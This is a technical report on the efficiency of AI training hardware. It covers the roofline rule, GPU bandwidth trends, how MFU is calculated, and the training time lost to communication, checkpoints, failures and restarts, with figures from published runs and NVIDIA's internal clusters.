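An arithmetic unit can't work on numbers that haven't arrived. The roofline rule, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, turns this into a limit on speed:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

A program's operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Dividing its peak 16-bit speed by that bandwidth shows that a program needs about 295 operations per byte to reach the peak.

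Multiplying large matrices easily meets this threshold. Multiplying two square matrices with $n$ rows takes about $2n^3$ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which comes to $3n^2$ numbers, or $6n^2$ bytes at 16 bits each. That is $n/3$ operations per byte, so on an H100, arithmetic speed becomes the limit once the matrices have about 890 rows. Three matrices of that size take less than 5 MB and fit in the chip's own cache.

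Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes only $2n^2$ operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, which is $2n^2$ bytes. At one operation per byte, an H100 can't exceed 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. Models do something close to this when they generate an answer one token at a time, which is why companies process many users' requests together.

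Real chips fall short of their peak arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models running time as the longer of the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data. Epoch AI fitted this rule to 111 measured inference runs on NVIDIA GPUs and estimated that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, where the bandwidth figure includes traffic between chips. If an H100 had the same losses, a program would need about 640 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied, more than twice the number calculated from the specifications.

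### Has the gap between memory and arithmetic kept widening?

The gap between GPUs' computing speed and their memory bandwidth has widened a lot over the long run. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew 30% a year among the fastest GPUs from 2007 to 2025. NVIDIA's specifications show that the growth was very uneven from one generation to the next.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach peak |
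|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 18.7 | 0.73 | 26 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 8 | 313 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 8 | 313 |

About two thirds of the growth since 2016 in the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed, counted in doublings, happened in a single year, when tensor cores made arithmetic almost seven times faster and memory speed barely changed. The gap nearly doubled again with the H100. Since then it has hardly changed for 16-bit arithmetic, although the H200 temporarily narrowed it by pairing the H100's arithmetic with faster memory.

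Shorter number formats also shrink the data, which complicates the comparison between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so the same bandwidth delivers four times as many numbers. On the GB200, 4-bit arithmetic is also four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the chip can do 625 operations for each number it reads in either format. The GB300 has the same bandwidth but 50% more 4-bit speed, which raises the 4-bit figure to about 940. The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth is therefore growing again, but only for developers who use 4-bit numbers.

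Across all the world's chips, however, total memory bandwidth is growing faster than total compute, at 4.1 times a year against 3.4, according to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis. These totals miss some designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq, a maker of inference chips, builds the memory into the processor, so its chip has no external memory bandwidth but moves data at 150 TB/s. For inference, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) now compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

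However, high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's overview. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar among the fastest GPUs rose only 5.6% a year before adjusting for inflation. For a program entirely limited by memory, price-performance has therefore improved by around 6% a year, not 49%. Few programs are entirely limited by memory, but for any program below the roofline's threshold, the rate falls between those two.

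### Why even a pure matrix multiplication falls short

The simplest test of a chip is to multiply large matrices repeatedly, with no model, no communication between chips, and many operations for each byte fetched from memory. Stas Bekman, a machine learning engineer, wrote a benchmark that tries many matrix shapes and keeps the best result. On the H100, the best result is about 794 trillion FLOP/s, 80% of the advertised 989 trillion.

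Part of the reason is the clock speed. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which can complete 1,024 16-bit operations per clock tick, and the advertised figure assumes 1.83 billion ticks a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA calculates its peaks from this boost clock, the highest speed the chip can run at. Continuous matrix multiplication uses about as much power as anything a GPU can do, so the chip often can't sustain that speed. If every tensor core were busy on every tick, 794 trillion operations a second would correspond to 1.47 billion ticks a second. The cores also lose some ticks waiting for data from the cache and switching between multiplications, so the true clock speed is probably somewhat higher.

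Matrix shape also matters, since the best shape for one chip may be a poor one for the next. Google Cloud's customer guide *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for the H100's generation may not make full use of Blackwell.

The best speed anyone gets from plain matrix multiplication on an H100 is 80% of the advertised peak, so a training run at 40% MFU is already at half of that speed. Perfect software could make the run 2 times faster, rather than the 2.5 times that the advertised peak would suggest. If new chips run into their power limits sooner, the 80% ceiling will drop, and part of each advertised gain will be unreachable even with perfect software.

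## Where does a chip's speed go during a training run?

Besides the speed lost to the limits of plain matrix multiplication, a training run loses speed by moving data, waiting and doing work twice. Developers can recover some of this, but the remedies compete for the same memory and links between chips, so fixing one loss often makes another worse.

### MFU for one run, worked through

The six operations per parameter per token come from three matrix multiplications, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs two, one to compute how the error depends on the matrix's input and one to compute how it depends on the parameters. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each of these is as large as the one in the forward pass.

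Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters trains on 1,024 H100s at 1 million tokens per second:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{6}}{1{,}024 \times (989 \times 10^{12})} = \frac{4.20 \times 10^{17}}{1.01 \times 10^{18}} \approx 41\%$$

At this speed the run gets through 10 trillion tokens in 116 days. At 50% MFU it would need 96.

The rule of six leaves out attention, the comparisons that a model makes between each token and the ones before it. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, give the usual formula with attention included:

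$$\text{operations per token} = 6N + 12 \times L \times W \times T$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $W$ the width of the attention calculation and $T$ the number of tokens in a sequence. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 64 billion operations to the 420 billion, and the MFU becomes 48%. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes a training system for Huawei's Ascend chips, counts only half of the attention term, because the attention calculation for each token excludes the tokens after it. With that count, the MFU is 45%. The same run at the same speed can therefore have an MFU of 41%, 45% or 48%, depending on how much of the attention term is counted.

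### What a chip loses on its own

Between its large matrix multiplications, a model does many small steps, such as rescaling numbers or adding one list to another. These do few operations per byte, so by the roofline rule memory bandwidth holds them far below peak speed. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all the arithmetic that MFU counts happens inside those multiplications. If they run at 80% of peak, the best that anyone gets from an H100, MFU can't exceed 56% for Llama and 40% for DeepSeek-V3, even if no chip ever waits for another. Programmers reduce this loss by fusing several small steps into one routine, so that the chip reads the data from memory once instead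 of several times.

Too little work per step has a similar effect. Enskat and Wiesner trained small language models on six kinds of GPU, one chip at a time, and varied how many sequences the chip processed together. MFU was around 1% with one sequence and 28% to 44% with 128. Even with one sequence, monitoring software showed "GPU utilisation" of 40% to 55%, and the chips drew about 60% as much power as with 128.

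Padding with zeros wastes little of a chip's speed when matrices are large and well-shaped, but more in mixture-of-experts models, which split their arithmetic into many small matrix multiplications. Developers can reduce this waste by choosing matrix sizes that divide evenly into tiles and by running the small multiplications together as a group.

The CPU also has to launch every routine that runs on the GPU, and each launch takes several microseconds. Mixture-of-experts models need many more launches for the same arithmetic, so the GPU can finish one routine before the next is ready. Like framework overhead, this delay matters more as GPUs get faster. One fix is to record a sequence of routines once and replay it with a single launch. In NVIDIA's tests on GB200 chips, this made DeepSeek-V3 train 10% faster but used about 7 GB more memory per chip.

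Chips often run short of memory during training because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion parameters, these can exceed 130 GB per chip, and an H100 has 80 GB. Programs therefore recompute some of them, and MFU doesn't count this extra work. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass and raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, so MFU drops by a quarter if the chip does arithmetic at the same rate. Chips with more memory need less recomputation. NVIDIA recomputed four kinds of results for DeepSeek-V3 on the H100, but only one on the GB200, which has 192 GB. Eight-bit numbers also help because they halve the space the results take up.

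Slow data loading leaves chips idle at the start of a step. Developers mostly avoid this by fetching data before the chips need it. Reflection, which built the open-weight model Beam, copied its training data to storage inside the cluster and kept a queue of prepared examples ready, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### What chips lose by working together

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and one chip would take centuries to train it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide the work. Chips can process different text, or they can hold different layers, different slices of the same matrices, or different experts, the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between.

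Chips that process different text exchange results once per training step, and much of that traffic can run in the background while they calculate. Chips that share a matrix have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications and usually can't continue until the exchange finishes. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that shared matrices produced more than 99% of the traffic in dense models of 39 to 145 billion parameters. The paper also reports that communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of each step for the five models in a partner company's production jobs, which ran on 384 to 1,664 GPUs.

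Some of this waiting comes from faults that are hard to spot. In Beam's training, a routine that rescales numbers occupied so many of the GPU's processors that the communication code couldn't get any. Reflection replaced the routine, which shortened each step by 10%. Reflection also found that Python's automatic memory clean-up could start at different times on different chips and delay communication between them, so it scheduled the clean-up to run on all the chips at the same time, every 50 steps.

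Developers often try to overlap communication with calculation, but more overlap isn't a reliable sign of a faster run. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh et al., 2026) found that settings with more overlap sometimes had longer steps because they also sent more data. The choice of training framework mattered far more. On identical hardware, the best settings found for one framework ran up to three times slower than the best settings found for another.

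Dividing a model by layers creates a pipeline, in which chips wait at the start and end of each batch. Suppose eight chips each hold an eighth of the layers, and the developer cuts the batch into eight pieces. While the first chip works on the first piece, the other seven are idle. The last chip finishes the last piece in the 15th time slot, so every chip works for 8 slots out of 15 and is idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, the batch takes 71 slots and the idle share drops to 10%. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, which need more memory traffic for each operation. A shorter pipeline reduces idle time without requiring smaller pieces. NVIDIA used eight stages for DeepSeek-V3 on the H100 and four on the GB200, whose larger memory holds more layers.

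Mixture-of-experts models have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. NVIDIA spreads DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts over 64 chips. H100s come in servers of eight, so these chips span eight servers, and links between servers have roughly a tenth of the bandwidth of links inside one. Without special software, this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time. A GB200 rack joins 72 chips with fast links, so all 64 fit inside one rack. In NVIDIA's tests on it, the main bottleneck was no longer the network but the CPU's delay in launching routines.

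Experts also receive unequal numbers of tokens. If the busiest chip gets 25% more tokens than average, the others wait for it, and the expert calculations run at 80% of the speed an even split would allow. Developers train the model to spread tokens more evenly, and NVIDIA's software can copy heavily used experts onto less busy chips.

### Very small models

In very small models, delays that don't depend on model size take up most of each step. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five Romanian language models on the same text with four H100s. Multiplying each model's step time by its MFU gives the time the arithmetic would have taken at peak speed.

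| Parameters | Time per step (seconds) | Arithmetic at peak speed (seconds) | Remainder (seconds) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 560 million | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 51% |
| 3.2 billion | 20.0 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 52% |
| 6 billion | 46.4 | 19.4 | 27.0 | 42% |

The arithmetic in a step grows almost ninefold from the smallest model to the next, partly because Rotaru also doubled the tokens per step. The remaining time grows by only a third. Rotaru attributes it to launching routines, synchronising chips and moving data, which take about as long for a tiny model as for a slightly larger one. If the smallest model's remaining 0.35 seconds stayed the same, a chip three times as fast would train it only 1.09 times as fast. For the 6-billion-parameter model he suspects memory and communication, but he didn't profile the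 run to check.

*EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a video recommendation model that ran at 1.43% MFU on six A800 GPUs. Such models mostly look up stored entries and do little matrix arithmetic. A small language model's low MFU can be improved, however. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a project that uses AI to write training software, first required changes for a 130-million-parameter model on a Huawei Ascend 910 to keep MFU at 13% or more, and later raised the minimum to 25%.

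### What developers report

Google introduced model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in 2022 with its PaLM model, which reached 46%. In 2024, ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55%, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. All three figures are for dense models, and developers have since moved towards mixture-of-experts designs and newer chips.

The table's 2025 and 2026 figures come from several kinds of work. *AsyncHZP* (2025) tested a method for dividing models among chips on two dense models and one mixture-of-experts model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch to study the filtering of dangerous knowledge. *Mecellem Models* (2026) continued the training of two small Qwen3 models on Turkish legal text. The Qwen3-235B figures are NVIDIA's published speeds in FLOP/s, divided by each chip's 16-bit peak.

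| Model | Type | Chips | MFU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | Model's own arithmetic |
| MegaScale (2024) | Dense | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | Model's own arithmetic |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Dense | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | Model's own arithmetic |
| Seed-OSS 9B and 36B (2025) | Dense | 256 | 40% and 46% | Best setting tested |
| 100B test model (2025) | Mixture-of-experts | 256 | 27% | Best setting tested |
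| Deep Ignorance 6.9B (2025) | Dense | 128 H100s | 56% | Includes recomputation |
| Qwen3-1.7B and 4B (2026) | Dense | up to 400 H100s | 19–21% | Median, without checkpoints and validation |
| Neurograf (2026) | Dense | 4 H100s | 12–52% | Typical step |
| Qwen3-235B (2026) | Mixture-of-experts | 256 H100s | 32% | Benchmark, equal load on experts |
| Qwen3-235B (2026) | Mixture-of-experts | 256 GB200s | 30% | Benchmark, equal load on experts |
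| Beam (2026) | Mixture-of-experts | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | Steady running, attention left out |
| Beam (2026) | Mixture-of-experts | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | Average, with warm-up after restarts |

The highest figure, 56%, doesn't fit the usual definition of MFU. O'Brien and colleagues found that their runs used about 8.32 operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual six, mainly because of recomputation, and they counted all of them. Counting only six gives the same run an MFU of about 41%. They also divided their speed by the best that anyone had measured on an H100 for plain matrix multiplication and got 70%, which falls to about 51% on the usual count.

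The Beam figures leave out attention, which made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in pretraining, the main stage of training. They also use a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the figure for a lower-power version of the chip. With the 2,500 trillion that Epoch AI lists for the GB300, the steady MFU would be 19%. Slow warm-ups after restarts pull the average down to 18%. Half of the restarts took more than 34 minutes to get back to 90% of the steady MFU, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had fully recovered.

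Leaving attention out of the operation count matters much more for long sequences. Beam's MFU was 13.7% when Reflection continued training the model with a maximum sequence length of 32,000 tokens, and 7.7% with a maximum of 512,000. NVIDIA's measurements suggest that part of this drop comes from how operations are counted. When NVIDIA lengthened the sequences for Qwen3-235B from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens on GB300 chips, tokens per second fell by 76%, but FLOP/s with attention included rose by 18% because each token needed far more attention arithmetic. A formula with a fixed number of operations per token would have given a 76% fall in MFU, even though the chips were doing more useful arithmetic per second.

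Runs that mix number formats have no single peak speed to use when calculating MFU. Pedersen and colleagues propose a combined peak that weights each format by the number of operations done in it. If an H100 does 90% of its operations in 8 bits and 10% in 16, the combined peak is about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s, a little below its 8-bit peak. They tested the method on a month of training with 6,144 GPUs, and the resulting MFU agreed with the chips' own counters to within one percentage point on average.

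### Is MFU falling?

MFU seems to fall from around 45% at the top of the table to around 20% at the bottom, but much of that drop comes from the change in model type. In the *AsyncHZP* tests, the mixture-of-experts model's MFU was 13 to 19 percentage points lower than that of the dense models on the same cards.

Differences among runs of similarly sized models are just as large. Rotaru's 1.5-billion-parameter model ran at 51% on four H100s, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Mecellem Models* ran at about 20% on up to 400. The larger cluster, the software and the amount of text per chip may all have contributed to the gap, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

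NVIDIA's benchmarks give the best comparison between chip generations, because the same company tuned the same models for each chip.

| Model and number format | H100 (trillion FLOP/s per chip) | GB200 (trillion FLOP/s per chip) | Gain delivered | Gain in peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 16-bit | 320 | 750 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 368 | 1,048 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

With Qwen3-235B, the GB200 delivered slightly less than its advertised gain over the H100, a loss of about 8% when measured in doublings. With DeepSeek-V3 it delivered more than the advertised gain, because its larger rack removed a network bottleneck that had slowed the H100. The DeepSeek-V3 test also favoured the newer chip by using 1,024 H100s but only 256 GB200s. These benchmarks therefore don't show overhead taking a large share of the gain from the H100 to the GB200.

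A vendor's benchmark is an optimistic guide to real training. NVIDIA forced an equal load on every expert, which removes the loss from uneven loads. Beam's 21% corresponds to about 470 trillion FLOP/s per chip, while NVIDIA's 16-bit benchmarks on the GB200, which has about the same 16-bit peak as Beam's chips, reached 750 and 857 trillion. The chips could evidently have run 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast on some other model in a test. Reflection didn't necessarily waste the difference, because Beam activates fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3 and so does less arithmetic relative to its communication.

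A low MFU can also be a deliberate choice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts designs on 64 GPUs. One design learned more per operation, but another had a higher MFU and got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware. The second design came out ahead over the longer run.

### What happens at greater scale

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model of much larger runs, since testing them would take millions of GPUs. They assumed three-month runs on H100s, with every expert getting an equal share of the tokens.

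The argument starts from a common rule that a developer should train a model with $N$ parameters on about $20N$ tokens. Training then takes about $6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$ operations, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs a hundred times as much compute and, to finish in the same three months, a hundred times as many chips. But the arithmetic in a single training step grows only slightly faster than the model, so each chip gets a much smaller piece of every matrix. Smaller pieces need more data movement per operation, and below some size moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

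Epoch AI puts that point at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or a dense model of around 15 trillion parameters. Such a run would occupy more than five million H100s even at 50% MFU. The limit is higher for the older A100 than for the H100. The H100's arithmetic improved more than its memory bandwidth and network, which makes it harder to keep busy.

Beyond that point, MFU declines, but a developer can still buy more chips. The second limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, is absolute. Training steps must run one after another, and in each step the chips must exchange results several times per layer. Each exchange takes at least about 9 microseconds, however fast the links are. With 120 layers and four exchanges per layer, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can have at most 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train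 a model with about 400 trillion parameters using about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/6,000 of the first limit. Its 21% MFU therefore has little to do with these scaling limits, and today's low figures aren't evidence that the decline Epoch AI predicted has begun.

Several of the assumptions have changed since 2024. The first limit depends on ordinary links between servers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that specialised high-bandwidth links could raise it to about 10³⁰. Racks of 72 chips partly provide such links, but in Beam's cluster a chip's link inside the rack was about 18 times as fast as its link to other racks.

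Developers also use larger steps than the 4 million tokens that Epoch AI took from GPT-3 and Falcon-180B. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a Huawei-trained model that began with 4 million tokens per step and moved to 16 million later in training, and *AsyncHZP* used 16 million throughout its tests. Four times as many tokens per step allow four times as many tokens in total and, under the $20N$ rule, a model four times as large, which raises the latency wall 16-fold. Larger steps help only while the extra tokens still improve the model. Epoch AI notes that a rule from Zhang and colleagues (2024), which ties the useful step size to the amount of training data, would move the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰. For Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens, that rule gives steps of about 34 million tokens.

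Updating the $20N$ rule, by contrast, lowers the latency wall. Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens for each active parameter, rather than 20. If developers keep that ratio, the 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens that fit into three months would train a much smaller model, and the wall would drop from 2 × 10³¹ operations to about 3 × 10²⁹. Steps of 16 million tokens would raise it to 5 × 10³⁰. Beam also has 52 layers instead of 120, and if far larger models could stay that shallow, the wall would then return to nearly 3 × 10³¹. These are rough calculations from Epoch AI's simplified formula, but they show how strongly the limit depends on choices that developers can change.

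A growing part of training also no longer runs as one synchronised job. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for Beam's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Around 80% of them ran the model to produce attempts, and the others updated its parameters. The chips that produce attempts work in separate groups that don't have to wait for the rest of the cluster, so a developer can add more of these chips without getting closer to the latency wall.

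## How much is lost to failures, restarts and idle chips?

Published training runs lose between about 3% and 23% of their time to failures and restarts, and Meta calculated a loss of more than half for a run on 100,000 GPUs. Companies also lose compute on chips that have no job to run, but the evidence on that loss is much weaker.

### How often to save a checkpoint

When a chip fails, a synchronised training job restarts from its last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat, but each one briefly pauses training.

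Let $\delta$ be the time that saving a checkpoint holds up training, $M$ the average time between failures and $T$ the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share $\delta/T$ of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it wastes $T/2$ of work:

$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval and the loss that goes with it:

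$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M} \qquad \text{smallest loss} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{M}}$$

Young derived a formula for the best interval between checkpoints in 1974, and engineers have used it for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval is 19 minutes. About 10% of the job's time is then lost, with 5.3% going to saving checkpoints and another 5.3% to repeating work lost in failures.

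Restarts add to this loss however often the job saves. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) describes how Daly later extended Young's formula to include recovery time. If each restart takes ten minutes, the job in the example loses a further 5.6%.

Only the part of a save that delays training counts towards $\delta$. A chip can copy its state to the server's main memory within seconds and resume work while the server writes the copy to storage. Cutting $\delta$ from 60 seconds to 18 reduces the loss in the example from 10.5% to 5.8%.

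### What real runs lost

The three-hour figure comes from Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 405B, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. The Uptime Institute, a data-center research body, calculates this as one interruption every three hours. Comparable figures are available for several newer runs.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers training at two scales at Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers with eight B200 GPUs each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives goodput for Reflection's model over 21.9 days. The table's entry for Meta's 32,000-GPU job is based on an assumed eight GPUs per server.

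| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 0.47 | – |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.29 | 3–5% |
| Meta, largest scale (2026) | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 0.80 | 56% by calculation |
| Solar Open (2025) | 480 | 56 hours | 0.89 | 2–3%, before restarts |
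| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 5.1 hours | 0.77 | 23% |

Beam lost far more time than Meta's 32,000-GPU job, even though it was interrupted only half as often. It lost an average of about 70 minutes per recovery over 103 recoveries, while Meta's job lost only five to eight minutes per interruption. The two companies may define lost time differently, and Beam's figure may include the slow warm-ups after restarts, but a tenfold gap is probably too large for definitions to explain. Beam's run delivered about 16% of its chips' peak speed over the period (77% goodput times 21% MFU) if its goodput already deducts the warm-ups, and about 14% if it doesn't.

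Meta's small loss also implies that its checkpoints are fast. With a failure every 2.6 hours, keeping the total loss to 5% would require each save to delay training by no more than 12 seconds, even if restarts took no time.

Solar Open's operators saved checkpoints every 134 minutes during the main stage, although the formula recommended every 45. Lablup puts the loss at 2.2%, against about 1.3% at the best interval, so the longer interval added little. Recovery took more time, another 3% to 6% with a failure every 56 hours. Loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it by hand.

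Most failures start in the hardware. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job to hardware, with GPU memory the largest single cause, and only 7% to software bugs. But software largely determines how much time a job loses to each failure. The hardest faults to handle were silent ones, where a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and some of the investigations lasted days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values.

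A chip can also slow down without failing, and then every other chip in the job waits for it. Lablup cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which slow participants affected 42.5% of jobs in production clusters and wasted 10.4% of GPU hours. Most of that waste came from uneven workloads rather than faulty hardware, so it is part of the loss in MFU, and adding it to the time lost to restarts would be a mistake.

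### Failures at 100,000 chips

If the failure rate per chip stays the same, ten times as many chips have ten times as many failures. The loss from restarts then grows tenfold, while the loss from checkpoints grows only about threefold because it grows with the square root of the failure rate.

Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. At the largest scale, a full recovery took up to ten minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

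The 44% depends heavily on the failure rate. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes at the rate of Meta's own 32,000-GPU job, and a ten-minute recovery would leave 80% of the time for training. It would fail every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate, which would leave 67%. Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes is therefore a bad case, though Salpekar and colleagues say it comes from production data.

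To shorten these stalls, Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs. Each replica trains a full copy of the model on different text and regularly exchanges results with the others. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. It copies the current parameters from the healthy replicas while they work on the next batch. At the end of that step, it contributes zeros to the exchange and receives the same update as the others, so it ends up with the same parameters. The full cluster now stalls for three minutes per failure instead of ten, and they put the effective training time at 80%.

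Some training steps omit the recovering replica's text, which could hurt the model. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on final quality, but they tested this with 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

Goodput falls mainly because developers use the new chips to build bigger clusters. Faster chips don't make these losses worse by themselves. A developer who buys chips three times as fast needs only a third as many for the same total speed, and so has fewer parts that can fail. Beam's chips had 1.6 times as many interruptions as Llama 3's, but they have about 2.5 times the 16-bit peak speed, so they had fewer interruptions per unit of speed.

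The power supply is a newer cause of downtime. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together, so a site's power use can swing sharply within milliseconds. Dong Jing's *AI数据中心用电新难题* summarises Bloomberg's reporting that these swings had cracked gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and worn out batteries within weeks or months elsewhere. One unnamed person involved in financing data centers told Bloomberg that some sites were running only about 80% of the time. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports that NVIDIA attributes 10% of data centers' power consumption to failures and restarts.

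### NVIDIA's measurement of its own fleet

Most published MFU figures come from a company's best runs. In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues reported that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks across a whole collection of NVIDIA's internal clusters. They consider 35% to 50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, so the efficiency of the rest was unknown.

To cover the rest, they built an estimate from two counters inside each GPU. The first records the share of clock ticks in which the tensor cores are working. The second records the clock speed, which they divide by the maximum:

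$$\text{estimated utilisation} = \text{share of ticks with tensor cores active} \times \frac{\text{clock speed}}{\text{maximum clock speed}}$$

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in 40% of ticks, and the clock runs at 1.35 billion ticks a second instead of the maximum 1.83 billion. The estimate is then 40% × 1.35/1.83, or about 30%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which model the chip is running or which number format it uses. The clock speed is realistic, because an H100 averaged 1.35 billion ticks a second when Pedersen and colleagues made it multiply very large matrices continuously.

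The method was first tested on matrix multiplications with known operation counts, using 500 random shapes for each combination of chip and number format. The counters typically read one or two percentage points too high because they include operations on the zeros that software adds as padding. Padding added up to 9% more operations for large matrices whose sizes suit the chip, and up to 12% for awkward sizes. After a correction for padding, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true value in at least 95% of the tests.

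The second check used 608 real training jobs on H100s, with 8 to 5,888 GPUs each. The average MFU was 25.1% according to the training software and 25.0% according to the counters. That close match is partly luck, since the two figures for the same job differed by 6 percentage points on average. The correlation between them was only 0.53, but it rose to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues removed 82 jobs for which the software had miscounted the model's operations.

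One of those 82 jobs was the mixture-of-experts run for which the software reported an MFU of 54% and the counters measured 26%. Its designers had shrunk the data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software's formula still assumed 2,048. The corrected formula gives an MFU of 18%. The counters also include recomputation and padding, which may explain their higher figure.

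The counters can therefore overstate MFU. For a different job, which trained a model to generate images and video, the reported MFU was 26%, while the counters gave 34%. Pedersen and colleagues treat the 26% as an error because it omitted recomputed work, but the usual definition of MFU excludes that work, so 26% was right.

The method is most useful for detecting that something is wrong. A robotics team noticed low utilisation on 256 H100s and found that someone had left on a debugging option that made the software run an extra check through the CPUs each time the GPUs communicated. Turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

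Size alone didn't predict a job's efficiency. MFU averaged 35% for jobs with 1,024 GPUs, 12% with 1,536, 24% with 2,944 and 14% with 5,888. These jobs came from a research group at the company that designs the chips, so an MFU below 15% on a big job isn't necessarily a sign of incompetence.

The month-long run on 6,144 GB200s normally mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers, but during some debugging periods the team switched to 16-bit only. The chips did about as many operations per second in 16-bit as with the mix, although their advertised speed is up to four times higher in the shorter formats.

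### Did 89% of xAI's chips stand idle?

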